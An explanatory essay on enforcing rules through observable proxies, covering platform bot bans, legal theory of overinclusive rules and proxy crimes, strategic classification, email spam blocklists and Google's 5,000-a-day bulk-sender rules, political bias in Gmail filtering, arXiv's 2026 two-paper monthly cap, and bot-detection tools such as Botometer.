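# Enforcing rules through a proxy when the harmful group cannot be singled out

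## How a rule can aim at one group and catch another

Enforcement by proxy means acting on something an enforcer can observe because it cannot observe the thing it wants to stop. Suppose a social media platform wants to remove deceptive coordinated accounts, which one organisation controls but which pose as unconnected members of the public. The platform can see posts, posting times and followers, but not who controls the accounts. It can often tell when software writes an account's posts, and many deceptive networks run on software, so it bans automated accounts, or bots, and suspends the ones it finds. X's 2026 campaign against bots works this way, as does the threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations of training that European regulators use to identify AI models that may be dangerous.

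The *target class* of such a rule is the accounts that cause the harm, and the *proxy class* is the group that the enforcer can detect and acts on instead. The two overlap only partly. If a platform bans bots to stop deception, the ban is *overinclusive* because it also catches harmless accounts, such as a weather service that automatically posts a forecast every hour. It is also *underinclusive* because it misses some harmful ones, such as a political operative who types messages under forty invented names. The loss to the weather service, and to any person the platform mistakes for a bot, is *collateral damage*. *Evasion* is leaving the proxy class while continuing the harm, as when the owner of a deceptive bot replaces the software with hired typists.

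### Detection error and proxy error

When the platform suspends an account that deceives nobody, the fault can lie in the detector or in the rule. A *detection error* is a mistake about who belongs to the proxy class, as when the platform takes a fast typist for a bot. A *proxy error* occurs when the platform correctly identifies a member of the proxy class that is harmless, such as a bot that posts tide tables. Better detectors reduce detection errors but not proxy errors, because they would still identify the tide-table account as a bot.

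The law professor Wickelgren (2024), in *A Framework for Understanding When Simple Rules Make Sense*, put the same separation into symbols. Let $a$ be the probability that the proxy gives the right answer about the goal of the law, and $b$ the probability that an observer reads the proxy correctly. The observer ends up right about the goal if both steps go right or if both go wrong, which happens with probability

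$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If the reading is perfect, $b = 1$ and the expression reduces to $a$. So for any proxy better than a coin toss, the result cannot exceed $a$. If $a$ is 0.8, for example, raising $b$ from 0.9 to 1 increases the result from 0.74 to 0.80, the most that improving the detector can achieve.

Sometimes the available evidence cannot separate the target group from everyone else at all. Suppose that a feature $x$ is exactly as common among harmful accounts as among harmless ones. Bayes' rule then gives $P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = P(\text{harmful})$, so the enforcer learns nothing from seeing $x$. If every combination of the available features is also equally common in both groups, a better algorithm on the same data won't help. This tends to happen when the difference lies in intent, consent or hidden coordination. A locksmith and a burglar may carry the same crowbar. An unsolicited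 newsletter may be identical to one the recipient requested. Fifty accounts that repeat a slogan may belong to fifty volunteers or to one office. To tell such cases apart, the enforcer needs a new kind of observation, such as a payment record or an informant's report. In most real cases, the observable features separate the groups a little.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts. Software runs 500,000 of them, and 100,000 of those are deceptive. People run another 50,000 deceptive accounts by hand, so 150,000 accounts, or 1.5% of the total, are deceptive. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the errors combine.

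With a perfect automation detector, the platform would suspend 500,000 accounts, of which 100,000 (20%) are deceptive. It would catch 67% of all deceptive accounts and miss the 50,000 that people run by hand. The other 400,000 suspended accounts are automated but not deceptive, so these errors come entirely from using automation as a proxy for deception.

A more realistic detector might flag 90% of automated accounts (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flag 1% of other accounts (its false positive rate). That 1% applies to 9.5 million accounts, so the platform suspends 95,000 accounts that are not automated along with 450,000 that are. About 17% of these 545,000 accounts are deceptive, assuming that the detector works equally well on deceptive and harmless bots and counting the 500 hand-run deceptive accounts that it flags by chance.

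If 50,000 deceptive automated accounts respond by switching to manual operation, even the perfect detector catches only 33% of the deceptive accounts, and 11% of the accounts it suspends are deceptive.

| | Accounts suspended | Deceptive among them | Share of suspensions that are right | Share of deceptive accounts caught | Harmless accounts suspended per deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
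| Perfect detector | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 67% | 4 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 545,000 | 90,500 | 17% | 60% | 5 |
| Perfect detector after 50,000 accounts switch | 450,000 | 50,000 | 11% | 33% | 8 |

Removing every detection error raises the share of correct suspensions by only about three points, from 17% to 20%. This matters a lot to the 95,000 account holders whom the platform had mistaken for bots, but it barely helps the rule target deceptive accounts. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the rule works. Treating every automated account as deceptive, and every other account as not, would be right for 95.5% of accounts, but suspending nobody would be right for about 98.5%.

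The last column of the table gives the break-even ratio of harms. With the perfect detector, the rule does more good than harm only if leaving a deceptive account in place is more than four times as harmful as suspending a harmless one. After the switch, it must be more than eight times as harmful. A platform could reasonably believe that either condition is met, since a network that disrupts an election does far more damage than the loss of a tide table. The switch may also reduce harm if typists turn out fewer posts than the software did.

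### Why lawmakers choose such rules anyway

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats rules as generalisations. Each rule has a goal, which he calls its background justification, and rule-makers turn that goal into something concrete. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to disturb diners. The ban also covers quiet dogs, and it does not cover loud children. On Schauer's account, such mismatches are unavoidable if there is to be a rule at all, because a waiter who judged each dog by whether it disturbed diners would be applying the justification and ignoring the rule.

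The economic argument for using a rule even when it catches people outside the target group goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), and its best-known form is in Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow distinguishes a rule, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, from a standard, whose content a judge settles after the act. For example, "No automated accounts" is a rule, while "No accounts that harm public debate" is a standard. Rules take more work to write because someone has to do the research first. Standards take more work to use because everyone who wants to comply must guess how a judge will decide, and the judge must then work it out case by case.

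A lawmaker writes a rule once and saves effort each time it is applied, so rules work best where the conduct is frequent. Kaplow's survey *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of dry-cleaning fluid. Thousands of small shops could never work out the environmental effects of disposal for themselves, so a list of permitted methods works better than a general duty not to pollute. On the platform, spending ten minutes investigating each of 10 million accounts would take about 1.7 million hours. The proxy's errors may seem worth accepting to avoid that work.

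One option is to keep the rule and add detail, for instance by exempting bots that provide a public service. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice from the choice between rules and standards, and argues that finer categories change behaviour only if the enforcer later sorts people into them correctly. If the sorting is close to random, the law works much as it would without the distinction. More detail can also help evaders. Kaplow's example is tax, where a more specific rule may show people how to get around it.

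Wickelgren's symbols help in judging when a proxy is worth having. Write $b_P$ for how accurately people can read the proxy and $b_G$ for how accurately they can judge the goal directly. Following the proxy serves the goal better when

$$ab_P + (1-a)(1-b_P) > b_G.$$

Speed limits pass this test easily. Every car has a speedometer, but drivers know little about how risk changes with the road and overrate their own safety. If the limit were right about safe driving 85% of the time and drivers read their speed correctly 99% of the time, the left side would come to about 84%, and few drivers could match that by instinct. He argues that company mergers fail the test. Lawmakers could forbid any firm in the S&P 500 from buying a public company worth over a billion dollars, and everyone would understand the rule, but it would block mergers that lower prices along with those that raise them. Limiting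 the ban to firms with competing products would serve the goal better but would bring back the expensive expert disputes the simple rule was meant to avoid.

### Proxy crimes and who bears the cost

Criminal law has made rules of this kind for centuries. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) defines a proxy crime as conduct that is harmless in itself and punished only to reduce some other harm. Its leading example is the possession of burglar's tools. Carrying a crowbar hurts nobody, but burglary is hard to prove, and police who find the crowbar can step in before the break-in. Jeremy Bentham's examples of "presumed offences" included rubbing out the marks on shipwrecked goods, which English law banned because whoever did so probably meant to steal them.

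Some writers use the term "proxy crime" for every overinclusive offence, including speeding. Bystranowski and Mungan use it more narrowly. Drunk driving is dangerous on average, even if a particular drunk driver gets home safely, so society has a reason to deter it for its own sake, which it does not have for possessing a crowbar. A ban on automation falls between these two cases, and it looks more like a ban on crowbars the more one considers harmless uses, such as publishing tide tables.

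The proxy conduct may also follow the harm. US law punishes people who carry more than $10,000 in cash across the border without reporting it, since criminals like to move their proceeds abroad. Or legislators may take the definition of the harmful offence and drop the element that prosecutors cannot prove. Bribery requires a quid pro quo, which officials usually agree in private without leaving a physical trace. The offence of accepting an illegal gratuity requires only the gift. Unlike most proxy rules, this one cannot be avoided by people who go on taking bribes, because every bribe is a gift, but it also catches more harmless gifts. People can avoid the bot rule and still deceive others, because deception does not require software.

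Bystranowski and Mungan set out when a proxy crime does more good than harm. Slightly rearranged, their condition is

$$\gamma\,[H(0) - (1-p)H(s)] > (1-\gamma)B(s) + C(s,\gamma).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of potential offenders in the population, $H(s)$ the average harm they would do when the proxy crime carries a punishment of severity $s$, and $p$ the chance that enforcement prevents the harm. $B(s)$ is the value of the innocent conduct that the punishment deters, and $C$ the cost of enforcing and punishing. The left side is the harm the rule prevents, and the right side is the losses it causes. Widening the list of burglar's tools to everything useful in a break-in raises $p$, because police can stop more people, but it also raises $B(s)$, because most people who carry a screwdriver have an innocent use for it. New York's broad wording made it possible to convict people over a screwdriver.

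The main objection is that such rules harm innocent people. In *Benton v. United States*, a 1956 case, police found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a hacksaw in a man's car, and a trial court convicted him under a law that punished anyone who could not satisfactorily explain having such tools. Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction on the ground that tools with so many lawful uses are too weak as evidence of intent. Many legal theorists object to all proxy crimes, because they let prosecutors avoid proving the real wrong beyond reasonable doubt and because the public can no longer learn from the conviction what the person did. *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?* (Alexander and Ferzan, 2018) finds the arguments for them unpersuasive, partly because there are other remedies for vague laws. How much weight the objection carries depends on one's view of punishment. *Retributivism,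 Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (Bystranowski, 2017) argues that people who think punishment must be deserved have strong reason to keep the standard of proof high, while people who judge it by results may sometimes want to relax it. The inequality above is an argument from results, so it can come out positive even though the owners of 400,000 harmless bots suffer for what others did.

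A common reply is that enforcers needn't apply the rule to everyone. Police rarely stop a driver who is barely over the limit, and Wickelgren thinks they are harder on speeding in heavy rain among pedestrians than on an empty road at dawn. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives*, a 2008 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, goes further and suggests that lawmakers can plan for some rule-breaking. Delivery firms that treat parking fines as a business expense will park illegally only where the stop is worth more than the fine, so the fine rations the spaces sensibly. On the platform, reviewers could spare the bots that are plainly harmless. If they recognised half of the 400,000 harmless bots, the share of correct suspensions under the perfect detector would rise from 20% to 33%.

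That is a real gain, but it is limited to what the reviewers can observe. Wickelgren notes that traffic police can take the rain into account but not the driver's urgent reason for hurrying. A platform that could reliably tell which bots deceive people would not have needed the bot rule. Leaks can also favour the wrong people. The Harvard note gives the example of gangs so violent that witnesses won't testify, which leaves the most dangerous criminals the safest from the law. Leniency can also weaken compliance. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that when a state leaves a clear rule unenforced, people learn that it lacks the capacity to enforce it and, to some extent at least, break it with impunity. An unenforced standard is a less clear signal, so people may go on complying.

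Bystranowski and Mungan prefer a remedy that depends less on the enforcer's ability to tell cases apart. The law keeps the proxy crime but lets the accused show that the underlying harm was absent, for example that a gift came with no quid pro quo. This turns the proxy into a *rebuttable presumption*, a classification that holds until the person classified shows that it is wrong. The accused, who can get the evidence more easily, now has to produce it. The legislator can set the standard of evidence low enough for honest officials to meet but high enough to be difficult for corrupt ones. Some innocent people will still have no evidence to offer, since it is hard to document a conversation that never took place. The remedy also does nothing about the deceivers whom the rule never caught.

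### Strategic classification

The worked example assumed that 50,000 accounts would switch to manual operation. A branch of computer science called strategic classification studies when people make such changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects people on their observable features. A player called Contestant sees it and may change those features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, so it starts to admit pupils by the number of books at home. Parents then buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The general lesson, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it.

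Contestant's decision comes down to one inequality. If $v$ is the benefit of escaping rejection and $c$ the cost of changing the feature, a person changes it when

$$c < v.$$

(Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so in their version $v$ is 2.) On the platform, suppose that a deceptive account earns its owner 300 dollars a month and that a typist to run it costs 100, so the owner hires one. The hobbyist behind the tide tables earns nothing and won't get up at four in the morning to post the next one, so that account is suspended. Harmful accounts have left the proxy class and harmless ones have stayed in it, which is how the share of correct suspensions fell from 20% to 11%. With other costs, the opposite could happen. A network that depends on running 100,000 accounts at once can't afford the typists, so a bot rule would hurt it badly. The argument over any particular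 proxy therefore depends largely on whether the harmful or the harmless can leave it more easily.

Jury can allow for people's responses when it sets the rule. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), applicants who score 50 or more deserve to pass, but applicants can pay to raise their scores slightly. Jury therefore sets the pass mark at 52, which people just under 50 cannot afford to reach. Deserving applicants who start at 50 or 51 must now pay to reach 52, which is collateral damage even though Jury classifies everyone correctly. This method also works only if undeserving people start further from the pass mark than deserving ones. A deceptive account that a person runs by hand starts in the same place as an ordinary one, so a higher pass mark would not separate them.

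Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places, half of which earlier researchers had labelled as spam. They set a value for how hard each feature is for a spammer to change. Dropping a link or a phone number is hard because the message loses its purpose, while changing the number of words is easy. Their classifier beat a standard one even with only a small amount of gaming, and even when they deliberately made those values somewhat wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' best response to each classifier instead of observing real responses, so the result depends on people behaving roughly as the model assumes. More recently, researchers have looked for a more realistic account of how people behave, as in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026).

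The enforcer could instead keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that it would stay secret, since details leak and outsiders can infer much of the rule by watching who gets rejected. The enforcer could also decline to decide uncertain cases. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models this option by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong decision and a loss between 0 and 1 to declining, for the extra work or lost coverage. On the platform, declining would mean sending an account to a human reviewer instead of suspending it, which makes sense when the loss from a review is smaller than the expected loss from a wrong decision.

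The choice of feature probably matters more than any of this. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) separates features that help cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. When people change a merely correlated feature, its relationship to the outcome changes, and a classifier built on the old relationship becomes less accurate. When they change a causal feature, the outcome itself can improve. Buying books and leaving them in the attic doesn't improve a child's schoolwork, and replacing software with typists doesn't make an account more honest. But a spammer who removes the link has more or less stopped spamming.

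## Volume and reputation as signs of spam: email filters and arXiv's submission cap

Email providers were enforcing rules by proxy long before social media platforms existed, because no mail server can observe the property that makes a message spam. Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation whose main blocklist screens mail for more than 3 billion people, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk, so neither a job enquiry to a stranger nor a newsletter to subscribers counts. The subject makes no difference. A charity appeal to a million people who never asked for it is spam, but an advertisement to a million subscribers is not.

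Both parts of the definition are imprecise. *The working definition of spam*, a set of course notes from the University of Oregon, sets no threshold for "bulk" beyond the obvious minimum of two. It also explains that the definition deliberately ignores content, partly to answer the charge that blocking spam suppresses free expression. On consent, the trade publication SC Media gives the example of retailers that send mass mailings to past customers because they think a purchase makes this acceptable, though the customers may disagree.

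The operator of a mail server can see an incoming message's text, the name the sender gives, the network address of the machine that delivers it, and how many similar messages have arrived that hour. The operator cannot see whether the recipient agreed to receive it. Since a requested newsletter and an unsolicited one can be identical, operators rely on signs that people who mail without permission tend to share, mainly high volume and a sending address with a bad record.

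### How a blocklist works

A blocklist is a database of internet addresses or domain names that its maintainers have linked to spam or other abuse. Many lists start from *spamtraps*, which are email addresses that the maintainers have never given to anyone, so no one can have permission to mail them. The maintainers infer that a sender who mails one person without permission is probably mailing many others the same way, according to *Define "spam"* (2010), a post by Word to the Wise, a consultancy that advises bulk senders. They therefore treat all mail from the sender's address as sent without permission, although the trap shows this for only one recipient.

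A mail server checks the blocklist by looking up the sending machine's address. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.15 connects to a company's mail server. The server reverses the four numbers to get 15.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name to the end, and looks up the result in the domain name system, the directory that normally turns names into addresses. If the machine is on the list, the lookup returns a code such as 127.0.0.2. If it isn't, the lookup returns an error meaning that no such name exists. On a match, the server refuses the message or counts the listing against it in a spam score. The check takes a fraction of a second, and the server can do it before receiving any of the message's text.

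An internet address does not reliably identify a sender. IPv4, the older and still common kind, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so providers have customers share them. A mobile operator may put hundreds of customers behind one address, and one infected laptop can get them all blocklisted. Small firms that send newsletters through a marketing company share its sending addresses, so one client with a bought mailing list can disrupt delivery for the others. Addresses also change users. If a spammer rents a cloud server, gets its address blocklisted and leaves, the next customer given that address may have its first invoices bounce.

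In the previous section's terms, these are mostly proxy errors. The maintainers were right that spam came from the address, so better spamtraps would not have spared the mobile customers or the new tenant.

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020) measured how often blocklists include reused addresses. Ramanathan and colleagues found shared addresses by crawling the BitTorrent file-sharing network for addresses with several users at the same time. They found reassigned addresses by using logs of address changes from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices in volunteers' homes and offices. They then checked 151 public blocklists, which cover spam and many other kinds of abuse. Between 53% and 60% of the lists contained reused addresses, and there were roughly 30,600 to 45,100 such listings. One listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users,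 and some lasted as long as 44 days. These figures are probably too low, because the method finds shared addresses only where people use BitTorrent.

That study is now six years old, but operators still share addresses among many customers. In *One IP address, many users* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare looked at visits to the websites it protects, rather than email. Site owners limited traffic from shared addresses about three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although the shared addresses were no more likely to carry bots.

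Spamhaus also runs a Policy Blocklist, which requires no evidence of abuse. It covers ranges of addresses that providers assign to home connections, on the reasoning that home computers rarely need to deliver mail straight to another company's server and that infected ones have sent a great deal of spam. The list also covers hobbyists who run mail servers at home, but Spamhaus lets them ask for the removal of a single address, which makes the listing a rebuttable presumption. This remedy works better here than it would for an official accused over a gift, because the hobbyist only has to show that the address belongs to a real mail server.

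### The 5,000-a-day rule

The largest mailbox providers have long used a different definition of spam. CircleID, which reprinted the 2010 post, describes it as mail that users complain about, and notes that providers who use this definition don't have to argue with senders over who gave permission. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced public rules based partly on this idea, which they began to apply in February 2024.

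Google treats a domain as a bulk sender once it sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail addresses within 24 hours. It counts mail from subdomains toward the total, so a shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a promotions subdomain is a bulk sender. A domain that reaches this volume once keeps the status permanently. Yahoo has similar requirements for bulk senders but declined to publish a threshold.

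Senders above the volume threshold can still get their mail delivered if they meet certain requirements. One is authentication. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send mail in its name. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that anyone can check against a published key. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees, matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Authentication doesn't show that recipients agreed to receive the mail, since a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it perfectly. But it lets providers attach a reputation to a domain as well as to an internet address, which helps small firms that share a marketing company's addresses.

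Senders must also include a one-click unsubscribe function in marketing mail, which the mail program can display as a button, and honour unsubscribe requests within two days. Receipts and password resets don't need this function. Google also asks senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%.

These duties supply part of the missing information. The button gives recipients an easy way to withdraw consent, and the complaint rate reflects the judgment of people who know whether they wanted the mail. The rate is only a rough measure. Some people press "report spam" on a newsletter they signed up for because it is quicker than unsubscribing, and others never open their mail. Users also rarely report messages that the filter has already sent to the spam folder, so a sender of unwanted mail can have a low complaint rate because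 the filter hid most of it.

Small senders can also reach the limit by chance more easily than large senders whose recipients are equally content. At 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is only 15 complaints. Suppose 0.2% of recipients complain on average, independently of one another. The daily count then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and reaches 15 on about 8% of days. A sender of 500,000 messages with the same average would expect about 1,000 complaints, with a standard deviation of about 32, and would practically never reach 1,500.

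Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules took effect, or 265 billion fewer over 2024. This is good evidence that senders complied, but weaker evidence that spam fell, because a spammer who set up authentication would also lower the count. In May 2025, Microsoft adopted a similar threshold for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. It requires these domains to authenticate their messages but only recommends an unsubscribe link.

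A bank that sends 5,000 statements a day harms nobody, but the rule still applies to it. Complying might take an engineer a few days, whereas a blocklist would have stopped the statements from arriving. Overinclusion matters much less when the enforcer asks members of the proxy class for something that harmless members can easily supply.

### Campaign email in the 2020 US election

A filter can also make more errors on some senders' mail than on others'. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. Because the researchers had signed up for every list, all of this mail was solicited, so none of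 it was spam by Spamhaus's definition.

In the 66 accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of messages from Republican candidates as spam and 8.2% of those from Democrats. Outlook filtered most mail from both parties, 95.8% of Democratic messages and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail than for Republican mail. Each service treated its 22 accounts much alike, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

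Iqbal and colleagues then tested whether the difference arose because the parties wrote different kinds of email. They paired Republican and Democratic messages with similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capital letters, separately paired messages on similar topics, and compared how each service treated the pairs. Most of the difference remained, and for Gmail it stayed above 40 points in every comparison. They concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some part, though they saw no reason to think the companies intended it.

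However, the study did not match messages on the sender's record, which filters also use. It could not observe how often other users had reported each campaign's mail, and it did not match on the sending server. Each side sent over 80% of its mail through four marketing companies, and the two sides had only two of those companies in common. The researchers thought it very unlikely that filters would penalise mail for coming through such large firms. But a campaign that buys mailing lists, or mails them too often, draws complaints whichever server it uses, and two messages with the same wording can come from senders with very different records. Iqbal and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam.

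Gmail also marked a larger share of a party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, with correlations of about 0.45 for both parties. The study cannot show that volume was the cause, because the election was approaching at the same time, but a filter that treats a sudden increase in volume as suspicious would produce this pattern. Campaigns send the most mail in the weeks before people vote, which is when a wrongly filtered message does the most damage.

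A second experiment tested how recipients' actions affected filtering. Reading the messages changed almost nothing. Moving everything from the spam folder to the inbox, which signals that the mail is wanted, cut Gmail's spam rate from 67.6% to 5.3% for Republican mail and from 8.2% to zero for Democratic mail when done five times over several weeks. The same action had little effect on Outlook and Yahoo. Even on Gmail, the remedy depends on people opening their spam folders, which Iqbal and colleagues note they rarely do.

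Google objected that the study's sample was small and its data old. It also ran a pilot programme from 2022 to January 2023, with the Federal Election Commission's permission, that exempted approved campaigns from Gmail's spam detection. Gmail instead asked users, when a campaign first wrote to them, whether they wanted its mail. The Republican National Committee, which did not take part, sued Google over the filtering in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and an amended version in 2024.

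The dispute then moved to consumer law. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to the head of Google's parent company that filtering Republican messages while letting similar Democratic ones through might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Google replied that its filters treat all senders alike, using objective signals such as whether people mark an email as spam or whether an advertising agency sends a high volume of mail that people often report. Both can be right, because a filter that applies the same signals to everyone can still wrongly filter far more of one party's mail if the messages its subscribers want show those signals more often. Checking whether Gmail does this would require its complaint records for each sender and some record of who had subscribed.

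### Spreading mail out and borrowing a good name

Spammers get around volume limits by spreading their messages over many addresses, a practice called snowshoe spam because a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight. A million messages from one address are conspicuous, but spread over 5,000 addresses they come to 200 each, about what a small office sends. A spammer could also stay below the 5,000-a-day threshold by sending 4,000 messages a day from each of 250 domains. At around ten dollars a domain, it would cost about 2,500 dollars to send a million messages a day this way, which a profitable fraudster could easily afford. Blocklist maintainers respond by looking for groups of related addresses and domains, but the wider the range they list, the more innocent neighbours they include.

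*Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (Ramachandran and Feamster, 2006) found both kinds of evasion in more than 10 million spam messages that arrived at a decoy domain over 17 months. Many came from infected computers that each sent only a few messages over a short time, too few to give a list much evidence about any one computer. A small share came from spammers who announced to the internet's routing system that a block of someone else's addresses was theirs, sent their mail, and withdrew the announcement soon after.

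Authentication shifted this kind of theft from addresses to domain names. In February 2024, the month when Google's and Yahoo's rules took effect, the security firm Guardio described a campaign it called SubdoMailing. Large organisations often point an old subdomain at an outside site, for example for a sweepstakes, and forget about it when the promotion ends. When the outside site's name expires, anyone can buy it and send mail from the subdomain. The attackers did this with names belonging to MSN, among others. Guardio counted more than 8,000 hijacked domains, which sent about 5 million messages a day. The mail passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC because the published records authorised it. This kind of hijacking began years before the new rules, but the rules made a reputable domain more valuable to steal.

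### arXiv's two-paper limit

arXiv has applied the same reasoning to scientific papers. It is a free archive where researchers post their work, usually before a journal has reviewed it. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is proper research in the right subject, without reviewing it in depth. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave arXiv's reasons for the cap. Before AI tools, writing a paper took long enough that few people could produce many, and moderators dealt individually with the rare submitter who did. AI removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In that last month it also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris called the cap a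 stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

arXiv permits AI as a research tool if authors disclose it. The target is what arXiv calls "thin papers of narrow scope", along with papers that slice one study into several. Gault (2026), reporting for the technology site 404 Media, quoted Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, on who writes them. A fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and this can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Unlike a mail server, a moderator can observe the hidden property, since reading a paper shows whether it is thin. arXiv does not have enough readers, so it counts papers instead. The count is almost never wrong, which means that nearly every mistake the cap makes is a proxy error.

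Whom arXiv's cap affects depends on which papers it counts. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, papers in all subjects count together, and rejected papers count, but papers that a co-author submits do not. A limit of three papers under consideration at once had already applied since 2024. Revised versions of a paper fall under a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

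In a post she drafted with an AI model's help, the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) describes the people the cap is likely to hurt. They include a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student who posts the chapters of a thesis, and anyone with a conference deadline. A paper that a moderator rejects by mistake also now uses up half of its author's monthly allowance. She argues that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should act against that group. She also points out that submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while total submissions doubled, yet the cap applies equally to every field.

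arXiv has a partial answer, because it did act against individuals before. Moderators could already limit particular submitters at their discretion, but someone has to look at a submitter's papers to make that judgement, and the moderators' time is exactly what has run out. The general cap needs no judgement. It also has a useful effect on authors who slice their work, since the easiest way for them to stay under two papers is to put the slices back together, and then the thin papers are gone too.

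Other ways around the limit do not reduce the harm. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. Avasthi notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can rotate its submitters in the same way. At two papers a month each, a group with ten eligible members can post twenty. Counting each paper against every author's limit would close this gap but cause a worse problem, because a physicist in a collaboration of 3,000 would lose a slot whenever any member posted a joint paper. Since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. The change makes it harder to add new submitters but does not restrict co-authors who already have accounts.

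arXiv also has a rule that relies on direct evidence. Since May 2026 it has imposed a one-year ban where a submission proves that its authors did not check what an AI model wrote. As 404 Media reported, the proof can be a reference to a paper that does not exist, or a chatbot's remark to the user left in the text. This catches few careful researchers, but the evidence is easy to remove. An author who deletes the stray remark escapes the ban with the same thin paper. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale. By July, according to CERN Courier, arXiv's rejection rate had climbed, and the number of papers that it held back for review had climbed faster still.

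Avasthi's own proposal resembles the bulk-sender rules. Submissions that link their claims to data, code and a record of how the authors used AI would move quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. Honest researchers produce most of this material anyway, while faking it for many empty papers would take a lot of work. The proposal would suit some fields better than others, since a pure mathematician may have nothing to attach except the proof.

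Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% from September. At two papers each, that many submissions would need at least 21,076 submitters, but the cap does not limit how many people can submit. The rise does not show that the cap failed, because October is usually busier than September. In 2024 the monthly count rose by roughly a sixth, from 20,569 to about 24,000. The same percentage increase in 2026 would have produced about 47,000 submissions, some 5,000 more than arXiv received. This comparison relies on only one earlier year, and the totals do not measure how many of the papers were worth a moderator's time.

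## How well researchers' tools recognise automated accounts

arXiv can count a submitter's papers almost without error. A platform that bans bots must first work out which accounts software runs, and a public profile rarely settles that. Most public evidence on how well anyone can do it comes from university researchers, who spent more than a decade building bot detectors for Twitter (now X) while the company let them download its public data for free. Their most widely used tool is Botometer, which Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. By 2022 it handled about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, a survey by one of its original developers.

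### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer learns from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human", each described by more than 1,000 numbers called features. Some features come from the profile, such as the account's age or the length of its screen name. Others record how often it posts, how its followers compare with the accounts it follows, and how many verbs and adjectives its posts contain. The program uses this data to build a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account posts more than 80 times a day, that ends in a vote for bot or human.

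In the early versions, the score was the share of trees that voted "bot". *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) explains that users kept misreading a score of 0.7 to mean that 70% of accounts with that score were bots, so the makers later switched to a scale from 0 to 5. Counting bots also requires a cut-off, and published studies have chosen very different ones. The Pew Research Center used 0.43, and a study of German political parties used 0.76.

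Researchers usually judge a bot-detection tool by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The early versions of Botometer reached 0.90 to 0.94 on the makers' own labelled accounts.

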